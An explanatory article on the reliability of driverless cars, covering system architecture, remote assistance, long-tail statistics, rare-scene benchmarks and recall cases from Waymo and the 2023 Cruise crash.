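# Reliability of autonomous driving systems over time: degradation, software faults and rare situations

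## Driverless cars, their parts and the ways they can become unreliable

A driverless car is a road vehicle whose automated driving system (ADS), a combination of sensors, computers and software, does all the driving without relying on a human to take over. Most driverless cars on public roads today are robotaxis, which passengers summon by phone and which belong to the company that runs the service. An ordinary car becomes unreliable mainly because its parts age. A driverless car's parts age too, but it can also fail because it meets a situation its software has never handled, its sensors detect less than they used to, the streets have changed since engineers built the software, or a software update introduces errors that the previous version didn't make.

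SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, 0 to 5. At Level 2, a driver-assistance system steers and brakes while a human supervises and remains responsible. At Level 4, an automated driving system (ADS) drives alone, but only in certain places and conditions, and it must handle its own failures by stopping safely. Level 5 would have no such limits on where or when the system can drive. Tesla has both supervised and driverless products. Owners of its cars can get only the supervised version of its Full Self-Driving software, which needs a human at the wheel, according to Engadget's *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year* (2026). Its robotaxi service includes the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. This difference affects how well crash statistics reflect reliability, because an attentive owner may prevent a crash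 by correcting the supervised system's mistake, whereas nobody in a Cybercab can.

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs the largest driverless fleet in the United States. It had 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Two recalls (formal safety-defect filings with the US regulator) in November covered 4,488 cars, apparently Waymo's entire driverless fleet, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. State data cited in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September. Tesla had 1,556 robotaxis on the Texas register of automated vehicles on 25 November, according to Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y*, though a registered car does not necessarily carry riders.

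Among Chinese operators, Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, according to its finance chief (am730, *小馬智行第三季業績 股東應佔虧損按年跌14%*). WeRide's *WRD 3.0 Becomes China’s First Four-Time Urban Intelligent Driving Champion* (2026) reports about 1,000 robotaxis in China at the end of April and 1,300 worldwide. Baidu (2026) reports that its Apollo Go service covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, but gives no fleet size.

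### One second of driving

At 35 mph, a common speed limit on city streets, a car travels about 15.6 metres in a second. Many times in that second, the ADS must sense the scene, identify what is in it, predict what other road users will do, choose a path, and operate the steering and brakes.

The cycle begins with the sensors. Waymo's cars carry lidar, which sends out laser pulses and times their return to build a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. Cameras capture details that shape doesn't reveal, such as the wording of a sign or the colour of a traffic light. Radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust that would obscure a camera's view. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) presents the combination as indispensable. Tesla has argued against this and relies on cameras without lidar.

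Perception turns raw sensor readings into objects with positions and meanings, such as a cyclist ahead to the right, a red light or a kerb. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company divides this work between two neural networks. The first, a "sensor fusion encoder", merges camera, lidar and radar data quickly enough for emergencies. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, gave the example of something appearing from behind a parked car in an interview for Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The second is a vision-language model, which handles images and text together and draws on general knowledge of the world. It is too slow to control the car, but it can supply a hint. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire and the next lane is physically clear, the car could drive past based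 on geometry alone, but the vision-language model can prompt a different route.

The next stage, prediction, estimates where each nearby person and vehicle will be in the next few moments. Planning then produces a trajectory, which is a path through space with a speed at every point. Developers used to write separate programs for these stages, but Waymo now has one network, the "world decoder", produce both the predictions and the trajectory. A separate validation layer checks the trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks it if it breaks a limit or risks a collision. The last stage, control, converts the trajectory into steering, braking and acceleration.

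Errors travel down this chain. If perception misses a barrier, the planner can produce a smooth and lawful path straight through it, and a validation layer that depends on the same perception may find nothing wrong. The reverse also happens, when the car detects an object correctly and then responds badly. From the kerb the two look alike. Waymo's own account of why its cars drove into freeway construction zones, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), allows for both: the software failed to recognise the zone, or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is the US regulator of vehicle safety.)

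### The map, the software release and the remote assistant

Waymo's cars also carry a detailed stored map, which the company treats as one more input alongside the sensor data. The map helps in poor visibility and at complicated junctions, and it frees computing power for whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. But if nobody has updated the map since roadworks began, it gives the driving system wrong information about the road, however good the sensors are.

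Everything the car does in that second depends on its software release, a particular version of the networks, code and settings. Waymo first trains large "teacher" models that are too big to run in a vehicle, then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour. Between releases, an automated evaluator called the Critic searches driving records for poor behaviour. Waymo generates better alternatives, trains on them, tests the result in simulation and deploys it once its safety process finds no unreasonable risk. Many cars run the same release, so its mistakes and improvements affect all of them.

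A remote assistant is a human who advises the car from a distance while the ADS keeps driving. Waymo's agents answer requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously. In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time, roughly one for every 43 vehicles. Signals take a median of 150 milliseconds each way between a car and a US centre, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. At 35 mph, a car therefore travels between 4.7 and 7.8 metres during a signal's round trip, not counting the time the human needs to look and think. Remote assistance can help a car that has stopped in front of a confusing road closure, but it is too slow to help when a child runs into the street.

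Companies differ in what they allow remote staff to do. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, told the US Senate that it limits its staff to giving information and advice (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo told Congress that some of its US staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla's staff may take control and drive at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which draws on answers from seven American operators. None of the seven would disclose how often its vehicles need help, so outsiders cannot tell how much a fleet's good record depends on remote staff.

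All seven assured the senator that their systems would disregard dangerous advice, but an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 gives reason for doubt. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, reports that an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The car sent the prompt because its own software had not settled the question, so it probably had little basis for rejecting the agent's answer.

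### Where a car may drive, and how it stops

A Level 4 car's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather conditions and hours in which the system may drive. Operators can change the ODD quickly, and regulators can also impose changes. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that in November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways until the company demonstrates that its cars can deal with construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo suspended freeway service in other states as well. Earlier in the year, while it worked on a software fix for cars that drove into flooded lanes, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. Narrowing the ODD in this way, known as a scope restriction, reduces how often the cars encounter construction zones or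 floods but doesn't make the software better at handling them.

If a driverless car cannot continue its trip because a part has failed or it has reached the edge of its ODD, it has no driver to take over. It must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stopped state that should leave everyone in as little danger as the circumstances allow, usually by pulling over. Several of the companies that answered Markey's office build their cars to do this when the link to the remote assistant fails, and Aurora's trucks pull off the freeway if they get no answer.

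But stopping is not always safe. More than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis halted one evening in Wuhan, China, some of them in the middle of fast traffic, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Some passengers were afraid to get out because other vehicles were passing on both sides. The police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries.

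### Faults, insufficiencies and a changing world

Two international standards cover different ways a car's electronics and software can cause danger. ISO 26262 deals with faults, which are defects in code, data or hardware that make the system depart from its specification, such as a broken wire or a programming error that makes the car misread its own speed. ISO 21448 deals with functional insufficiencies, where every component works as specified but the result is still not good enough for the situation. For example, a camera may meet its specification and still fail to distinguish a pale lorry from a pale sky. Engineers repair a fault by making the system meet its specification, but to address an insufficiency they have to extend the specification, retrain a neural network or keep the car away from the situation.

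Real cases are harder to classify as faults or functional insufficiencies. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which a Waymo car on a faster road "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that may be impassable. The perception system had evidently worked. The defect was a fault if Waymo's requirements called for a stop, but a functional insufficiency if no requirement covered deep water on a fast road, which seems more likely. Learned software makes such cases harder to judge than the standards suggest, because a neural network contains no line of code that specifies what to do about floods. One can only compare its behaviour with the requirements the company set for it.

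A driverless car can also become unreliable because the world changes, which differs from both categories. If a city moves a junction's stop line, the car's map becomes wrong, even though the software has not changed and was adequate when engineers tested it. Engineers use the term "drift" for a growing gap between the conditions a system was built for and those it meets.

This is why "degradation" needs some care when the word applies to a driverless car. A brake pad loses material at every stop, so its chance of failing rises with use. Software has no equivalent. A copy of a release is the same after 100,000 miles as on its first day, and if its performance falls, either its inputs have changed or somebody has replaced it. A simple sum shows where the change can enter. Let *r* be the number of times per mile that a car meets a given kind of situation, and *p* the probability that the release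 handles it wrongly. Adding up all the kinds of situation gives the expected number of errors per mile:

*E* = *r*₁*p*₁ + *r*₂*p*₂ + *r*₃*p*₃ + …

A dirty or ageing sensor raises *p* in many terms at once. A change in roads or traffic raises *r* for situations that the release handles badly, or adds new terms. A new release changes the values of *p* and should lower most of them. If a value rises because behaviour that used to be correct is now wrong, the release contains a regression. A scope restriction sets some values of *r* to zero.

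Rare errors occur more often as a fleet grows. If a situation comes up once in 10,000 miles and the software gets it wrong one time in a thousand, there will be one error per 10 million miles on average. A private motorist who drives 13,000 miles a year would take more than 700 years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet was driving about 6 million driverless miles a week by late November 2026, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. At that pace, the same error would occur about every 12 days.

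### Safety, reliability and availability

Safety is measured by harm, in crashes, injuries and deaths per mile, while reliability is measured by how often the car behaves correctly, per mile or per encounter, whether or not anyone is harmed. The car in Austin hurt nobody, but the incident was still a failure of reliability. Measuring per mile or per encounter can give very different results. A fleet that wrongly passes ten stopped school buses in a million miles has a tiny error rate per mile, but if it met only fifty stopped buses over that distance, it got one in five wrong.

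Availability means that the car keeps running and the service stays open. The failure of availability that stranded passengers in Wuhan also put their safety at risk. More often, an operator gives up some of one to protect the other, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways across the country. A car that pulled over at every doubtful reading might seldom hit anything, but its passengers would often arrive late, and the traffic behind it would have to go around it.

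## Why rare situations keep appearing

Most driving is routine, and software handles it well because its training data contain thousands of similar examples. The rest is called the long tail, which consists of so many kinds of rare situation that meeting one of them is not unusual. Some involve strange objects. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, has seen stop signs at naval air stations that require drivers to give way to crossing jet fighters.

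Other situations combine ordinary things in a way that changes what the car should do. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. The car should stop for both, but it can go once the pedestrian has crossed, whereas it must wait for the worker to flip the sign to "slow". Any good training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but perhaps not this combination.

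Whether a situation is rare for a driving system depends on how often it appears in the training data, which may differ from how often it occurs on the street. Koopman's team tested a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

### Two fleets with the same record

Koopman's talk *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) uses a numerical example to show how a long tail of rare surprises can make testing ineffective. This version divides the distances by 100. Fleet A faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per million miles on average. Fleet B faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion miles on average. Both fleets therefore average one surprise per 10,000 miles, and their incident rates look the same. Each fleet then drives 10 million miles, and its engineers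 fix every kind of surprise they have seen.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Surprises in 10 million miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Different kinds seen | almost certainly all 100 | about 995 |
| Share of surprises that the fixes remove | nearly all | about 1% |
| Miles per surprise afterwards | too many to measure | about 10,100 |

Fleet A encounters each kind of surprise about ten times. The chance that it misses a particular kind is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. In fleet B nearly every surprise is the first of its kind, so the engineers make ten times as many fixes as for fleet A and gain almost nothing. Even this example is optimistic, since it assumes that every fix works at once and breaks nothing else. Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a heavy tail could defeat any development method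 based on driving, failing and fixing.

A larger fleet meets rare kinds of situation sooner. At Waymo's pace of about 6 million miles a week, a once-in-a-billion-miles situation comes up about every three years. With ten times as many cars, it would come up about every four months. If fleet B drove at Waymo's pace and its engineers fixed each kind of situation the first time it appeared, they would need a little over two years to halve the surprise rate and nearly 15 years to cut it by 99%. With ten times as many cars, they would need under three months to halve it and about a year and a half to cut it by 99%.

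But the larger fleet also meets more surprises. Fleet B would start with 600 surprises a week at Waymo's pace, and 6,000 a week at ten times that size. Even after engineers halved the rate per mile, the large fleet would still have 3,000 a week, five times as many as the small fleet began with. People could therefore hear of more and more incidents while each car became more reliable. Expansion to new cities also adds local surprises that the cars' earlier miles did not include, such as the chairs that residents of some cities put in the road to reserve a parking space.

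### Estimating what a fleet has yet to meet

Nobody knows in advance how many kinds of surprise a real fleet faces, so its engineers cannot simply look up whether it resembles A or B. They can estimate it from their own records, with a method that Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Let *N* be the number of surprises so far and *N*₁ the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is then:

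share of future surprises that will be of unseen kinds ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

If a kind of surprise occurs λ times per mile, the chance of not having met it after *m* miles is e^(−λ*m*), so on average it contributes λe^(−λ*m*) to the future rate of unseen surprises. The chance of having met it exactly once is λ*m*e^(−λ*m*), which is *m* times that contribution. Summed over all kinds, the future rate of unseen surprises is therefore about *N*₁/*m*. The rate of all surprises is about *N*/*m*, so unseen kinds make up about *N*₁/*N* of future surprises.

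After 10 million miles, fleet A will almost certainly have no kind that it has met only once, so its estimate is zero. Fleet B will have met about 990 kinds once and five kinds twice. Its estimate is 990/1,000, so 99% of its future surprises will be new, which agrees with the table. The engineers can work this out without knowing that there are 100,000 kinds.

One example of a situation may not be enough to learn from, however. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the Good-Turing method to machine learning by setting a minimum number of examples for each kind of situation and estimating how much of a system's future use will involve kinds with fewer examples than that. If the minimum were two, fleet B's engineers would have enough data on only five of their 100,000 kinds of situation.

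The estimate also depends on what the engineers count as one kind of incident. If they record each incident under its own heading, *N*₁ equals *N*, and every future surprise appears to be new. If they file everything under "obstacle in road", the estimate drops to zero, and there seem to be no new kinds left to find. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical definition: a failure can count as new only if the fixes already in place would not deal with it. The paper also replaces the simple ratio with an upper limit that stays valid however often a developer checks it and whenever testing stops. The method was tried on records of AI coding agents, not cars, and its basic form assumes that the mix of situations stays the same, which is doubtful for city streets.

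### The curse of rarity

After developers find a rare situation, a neural network must still learn from it. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that this learning is the central difficulty, whether or not the distribution of dangerous events has a long tail. Fleet A, for example, has only 100 kinds of surprise, but its developers have about ten examples of each, scattered across 10 million miles of mostly uneventful driving.

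A network learns through many small corrections to its parameters. At each step, the training program calculates a correction from every example in a batch and averages them. If only one example in a million shows a dangerous situation, the others contribute nothing, on average, to the correction that would make the car safer there, but each adds random scatter. Liu and Feng prove that if a share ρ of the examples is critical, the variance of the average, which measures its scatter, is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the program ignored the ordinary examples. Since variance falls in proportion to the number of examples, a developer whose data has one critical example in a million would need at least a million times as many unsorted examples as critical ones to get an equally clear correction.

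The proof assumes that ordinary examples produce corrections as large as critical ones do. Liu and Feng expect this to be roughly true at the start of training. Later, once the network handles routine driving well, ordinary examples should produce only small corrections, so the penalty should shrink.

*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives a reason why rare situations may be hard to learn from recorded driving. A driver often has several safe choices, such as merging now or waiting, but the recording contains only one. Training pushes the network towards whichever choice the driver happened to make, even if the network has correctly learned that both are acceptable. Over *T* training steps, these random pushes accumulate in proportion to √*T*, while the useful signal from a rare case with probability *p* grows as *pT*. For the signal to stand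 out, *T* must be proportional to 1/*p*², so a case that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many steps.

They derive this for a very small network. Their company, Mobileye, supplies driver-assistance technology and promotes its own method for avoiding the problem. They also make the pessimistic assumption that the right answer for each rare case can be set at random, so nothing the network learns about one case helps it with another.

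Developers can avoid much of the penalty by training on the critical examples, if they can recognise them. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, points out that the network needs not only crashes but also near misses in which the car did the right thing. Developers can also generate more rare examples. *OpenLongTail* (2026) converts ordinary single-camera videos of rare events into the synchronised multi-camera views that a driving model needs, and models trained with these views drove more robustly in simulation.

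### When one fix covers many kinds

Fleet B's prospects look so poor because the example treats its 100,000 kinds as unrelated. If they instead fell into 100 families of 1,000, and a fix for one member worked for the whole family, each family would turn up once per million miles, as in fleet A. If a fix covered only ten kinds, there would be 10,000 families, each occurring once per 100 million miles. After 10 million miles the engineers would have seen about 9.5% of them, which is better than 1% but still leaves most surprises in place. The strength of Koopman's argument therefore depends on how far a fix carries over to situations that nobody has seen yet.

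We can expect some carry-over from familiar situations to rare ones. A car that stops for any large object in its lane does not have to distinguish a sofa from a fridge. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) makes the related point that a rare case is not necessarily difficult, even if it never came up during development. In the earlier error sum, a situation can have both a tiny *r* and a tiny *p*.

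Koopman is less hopeful, and warns that retraining may not fix even the problem that prompted it. He suspects that this is partly due to end-to-end learning, in which a single network turns sensor data directly into a driving plan, with no separately programmed stages between. If the network has learned a faulty behaviour, engineers may struggle to find training data that will remove it. Researchers cannot work out from theory how well such networks generalise, but they can measure it in experiments.

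### Scores on data sets of rare scenes

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents Waymo's test, the most widely used of this kind. It defines 11 categories, including construction zones, debris, cyclists losing control and vehicles cutting in. In a check on 6.4 million miles of driving records, an automatic search selected 0.1% of the distance, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, leaving 0.03%. (Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* page gives 0.003%, which doesn't fit the paper's figures.) The finished set has 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each: 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for a test with hidden answers.

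In the test, a model receives 12 seconds of video from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a rough instruction such as "go left". It must plot a path for the next five seconds. Human raters have already scored three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. If the model's path stays close enough to one of them, it gets that path's score. For a car travelling at about 25 mph or more, "close enough" after five seconds means within 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthways. Beyond those limits the score falls steeply, but never below 4.

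Scores have risen slowly. *Poutine* (2025), a vision-language model that won Waymo's 2025 challenge, scored 7.99 on the hidden test. *DriveMA* (2026) reached 8.08. In October 2026, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa) reported 8.135, higher than any of the ten earlier methods it lists. Results are clearly worse on scenes that Waymo hand-picked as challenging. The smaller version of *DriveMA* scored 8.06 overall but 7.25 on those scenes.

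*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports a score of 8.13 on the validation clips for the path the recorded car actually took, which it labels "Human Driver". These scores don't show that the best models now drive as well as people in rare situations, because the model score of 8.135 comes from different clips and some of Waymo's recordings are of autonomous driving. The average can also hide bad failures. A model that earned 9 in 82% of scenes and the minimum of 4 in the other 18% would average 8.1. Because scores can't fall below 4, a plan to drive into a pedestrian can receive the same score as a harmless path that none of the raters had considered.

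Still, the results contain evidence of generalisation. Seo and Joa used an existing model, Alpamayo 1.5, trained on a different vehicle with a different camera arrangement. They left the model unchanged, converted Waymo's images to the format it required, and trained only a small controller on 120 Waymo scenes. On 358 other scenes from the validation clips, the model scored 8.24 without the controller and 8.30 with it, so most of its ability came from driving data that Waymo had not supplied. In a simpler experiment by Xu and colleagues, training on Waymo's own rare clips raised a baseline model's score only from 7.14 to 7.22.

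### Does reasoning in words help?

Several of these systems are vision-language-action models, which write out reasoning about the scene before producing a path. Liu and Feng suggest better reasoning as one possible way to address the curse of rarity, since people learn to drive in under a hundred hours by drawing on what they already know. *nuReasoning* (2026) presents a data set of rare scenes from four cities with human-checked explanations, and reports that training on these explanations improves both a model's answers about a scene and its driving plans.

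But a model's driving can differ from its written reasoning, as *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports. A model can also follow reasoning that is wrong. In one of Seo and Joa's scenes, the text called for a lane change that the road did not allow, and the planned path left the route. They measured the effect of reasoning by running Alpamayo 1.5 through 300 ten-second scenes in a simulator. The model completed 243 scenes without leaving the road or causing a collision when its reasoning was removed, 252 with the reasoning in place, and 262 when a controller also adjusted how strongly the text influenced the path. Reasoning helped a little, but even the best version failed in 38 scenes.

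A planner may not need a language model to score well on Waymo's test. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 8.11 without one. Its planner proposes 64 paths, examines the parts of the camera images that each path would pass through, and chooses the path with the highest predicted score. Attending to the whole image in full detail worked less well. In at least some rare scenes, detecting a small but decisive detail, such as a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, therefore seems harder than working out what it means.

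### Driving through unfamiliar scenes

Waymo's test is open-loop, meaning that the model's planned path doesn't affect the images it receives later. If the path would drift towards a kerb, the later images don't show the kerb getting closer. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, so each action changes its next input.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measured generalisation directly, in a closed-loop test on 100 pairs of short routes built in the CARLA driving simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains a situation familiar from standard CARLA training and the other an unfamiliar variant, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian. Any difference in performance should therefore come from the changed situation. Across seven models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the unfamiliar routes. TransFuser++,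 which uses cameras and lidar, succeeded on 78.5% of the familiar routes and 61.1% of the unfamiliar ones.

This is far from the total failure on unseen kinds assumed in the calculation for fleet B. But the average covers large differences between types of change. For the four strongest models, a score combining success and driving quality fell by only 7.2% where the car had to slow or stop for something that looked unfamiliar. It fell by 33.6% where the car had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 53.6% where it needed behaviour that was rare in the training data, such as waiting at a completely blocked road or following people walking in the lane. A fix may therefore cover a large family of situations when the model has already learned the right response, and a much smaller one when the response is new.

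Some of the failures show that the models had learned cues specific to CARLA instead of a general idea of free and blocked road. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at a roadworks site but zero after the researchers removed the traffic cones, although the large warning sign still stood in its lane. Poor vision cannot explain this failure, because the simulator gives PlanT 2.0 the exact position of every object. When the researchers put a wall across the road, in most cases with a photograph of a road printed on it, the scores of all four models fell from nearly perfect to zero. This included TransFuser++, even though a picture does not affect its lidar.

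The scenes were solvable, since a hand-written program with full information from the simulator succeeded on 95.3% of the unfamiliar routes. Yet the size of the drop probably doesn't carry over to commercial robotaxis. CARLA's standard scenarios reuse a small stock of objects, which encourages narrow habits, while an operator's training data come from millions of miles of real streets. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to the simulator. Newer models have made some progress on the unfamiliar routes. *BLUE* (2026) raised the success rate of SimLingo, one of the seven models, from 55% to 59%.

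How the models failed may matter more than how often. They usually kept following the lane without slowing down or waiting. SimLingo sometimes reported and followed a car or cyclist that did not exist while driving towards real pedestrians. Koopman thinks that training alone will not make the remaining risk acceptable for at least a decade, if ever, and that robotaxis will depend on remote assistants until then. An assistant who waits for requests can help only if the car detects the problem.

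## How unusual situations defeat the driving software

In a simulator, researchers can look up exactly what a model detected before it failed. For cars on real streets, most public evidence comes from recall reports, which the operators write themselves and file with NHTSA. These reports and one long engineering investigation make it possible to trace several failures to a stage of the driving cycle, though sometimes only tentatively.

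### Perception: chains, gates and a utility pole

Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo's cars ran into chains, gates and similar barriers at least 16 times, injuring nobody. NHTSA cited seven of these collisions when it questioned the company in May 2024, and Waymo then disclosed nine more, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). A chain across a driveway is hard to perceive because few laser pulses hit something so thin. A gate may close as the car approaches.

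NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* attributes the crashes to software that sometimes failed to detect objects such as chains. Waymo is less definite, blaming either "the manner in which the object was detected" or the system's response to the detection. The software may have missed a chain entirely, dismissed it as harmless, or recognised it but failed to brake in time. Better sensors would help mainly in the first case.

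The pole crash is easier to place. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, when it hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
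- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, as can happen during a pullover.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo does not define the damage score. Presumably it estimates how much harm hitting an object would do, so that the car doesn't brake hard for a drifting plastic bag. If so, the software detected the pole but classified it as safe to hit.

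The other conditions suggest how such an error could have gone unnoticed. The software might have given low scores to many poles while the cars still avoided them because the map showed a kerb in front of the pole, a parked car stood beside it, or the route ran down the middle of the road. Koopman, in *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), bets that the car could have driven down the centre of the same alley without trouble.

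The conditions also tend to occur together. In an alley, poles often stand at the edge of the paving with no kerb in front of them, and a car collecting a passenger there has to pull over. Multiplying the four separate probabilities would therefore have greatly underestimated the chance of the crash.

### Prediction: the towed pickup truck

On 11 December 2023, also in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup truck backwards along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road. The pickup's rearmost wheels were turned to one side, so it travelled at an angle, partly in the next lane. A Waymo car came up behind it in that lane and clipped it. The tow truck carried on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

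Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) says the automated driving system may have wrongly predicted where the towed pickup would go. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup. Waymo has not published the path its software predicted, but a vehicle usually travels in the direction it points, and a trailer that has swung out usually swings back. A prediction based on either assumption could have shown the pickup clearing the lane.

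The mismatch lasted long enough that the software could have corrected itself. Many times a second, new sensor readings would have shown the pickup still in the lane. If the software based each new forecast on the same wrong assumption, without checking whether its earlier forecasts had been right, it would have repeated the error until the collision. The second car ran the same software, so it could make the same mistake a few minutes later.

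### Decision: the flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas, detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down and drove in, which helps in a puddle but not in water deep enough to carry a car away. Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that the city was having severe weather, and Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away.

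Waymo's filing with NHTSA gives no cause, but it limits the defect to "higher speed roadways". This suggests that the software may have weighed the water against the danger of stopping in fast traffic. Let *P* be the probability that the water is impassable, *F* the expected harm from driving into impassable water and *S* the expected harm from stopping. If shallow water is harmless, a planner that minimises expected harm should stop when:

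*P* > *S* / *F*

On a quiet street, *S* is close to zero, so even a small chance of deep water is enough reason to stop. On a fast road, another vehicle might hit the stopped car from behind, so *S* is larger and the planner needs stronger evidence of deep water before stopping. If the planner's estimate of *F* is too low, perhaps because nearly all the flooded lanes in its training data were shallow, the car can drive into water that the perception system has correctly flagged as dangerous.

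Waymo has not said that its planner works this way, but in a later filing with NHTSA on freeway work zones, it left open the possibility of a similar mistake in what the software prioritizes.

### Memory: the officer behind the traffic

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car approached a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled it to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. TecnoAndroid and AutoSpies give this account in their summaries of Waymo's recall filing. A crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) appears to describe the same event. It places the crash in Austin, Texas, gives the Waymo car's speed as 8 mph and reports no injuries, though both cars were towed.

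Both summaries conclude that the software lost the instruction when it lost sight of the officer. Tracking software can estimate the position of a hidden object for a while, but knowing that a person was behind the lorry would not have been enough here, because the car also had to store the instruction to stop and obey it until an officer waved it on. Once the officer has lowered the hand, sensors can no longer detect that instruction, so a system that relies mainly on the last few seconds of sensor data can lose it.

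The software may also have retained the instruction but treated the end of the crossing traffic as permission to go, as it would at an ordinary stop sign, which would be consistent with the published facts. If so, a longer memory would not correct the error.

### A chain of errors: the Cruise crash of 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was driving through a junction in San Francisco. In the next lane, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her in front of the robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise, reconstructed the sequence from the car's recordings (Cruise, 2024).

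| Seconds from the robotaxi's contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk ahead. The robotaxi keeps accelerating as she crosses its lane. |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan now point to a possible collision. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. The robotaxi is travelling at 17.6 mph. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead. |
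| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends its first commands to brake and steer. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops with her underneath it. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph. |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation makes the software begin another stop. |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest. |

The ADS had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. It checked whether she or the Nissan would cross the robotaxi's path, but not whether they might hit each other. After the Nissan struck her, the ADS tracked and classified her only intermittently. It finally braked because something was in the road ahead, but it had not identified this as the same woman.

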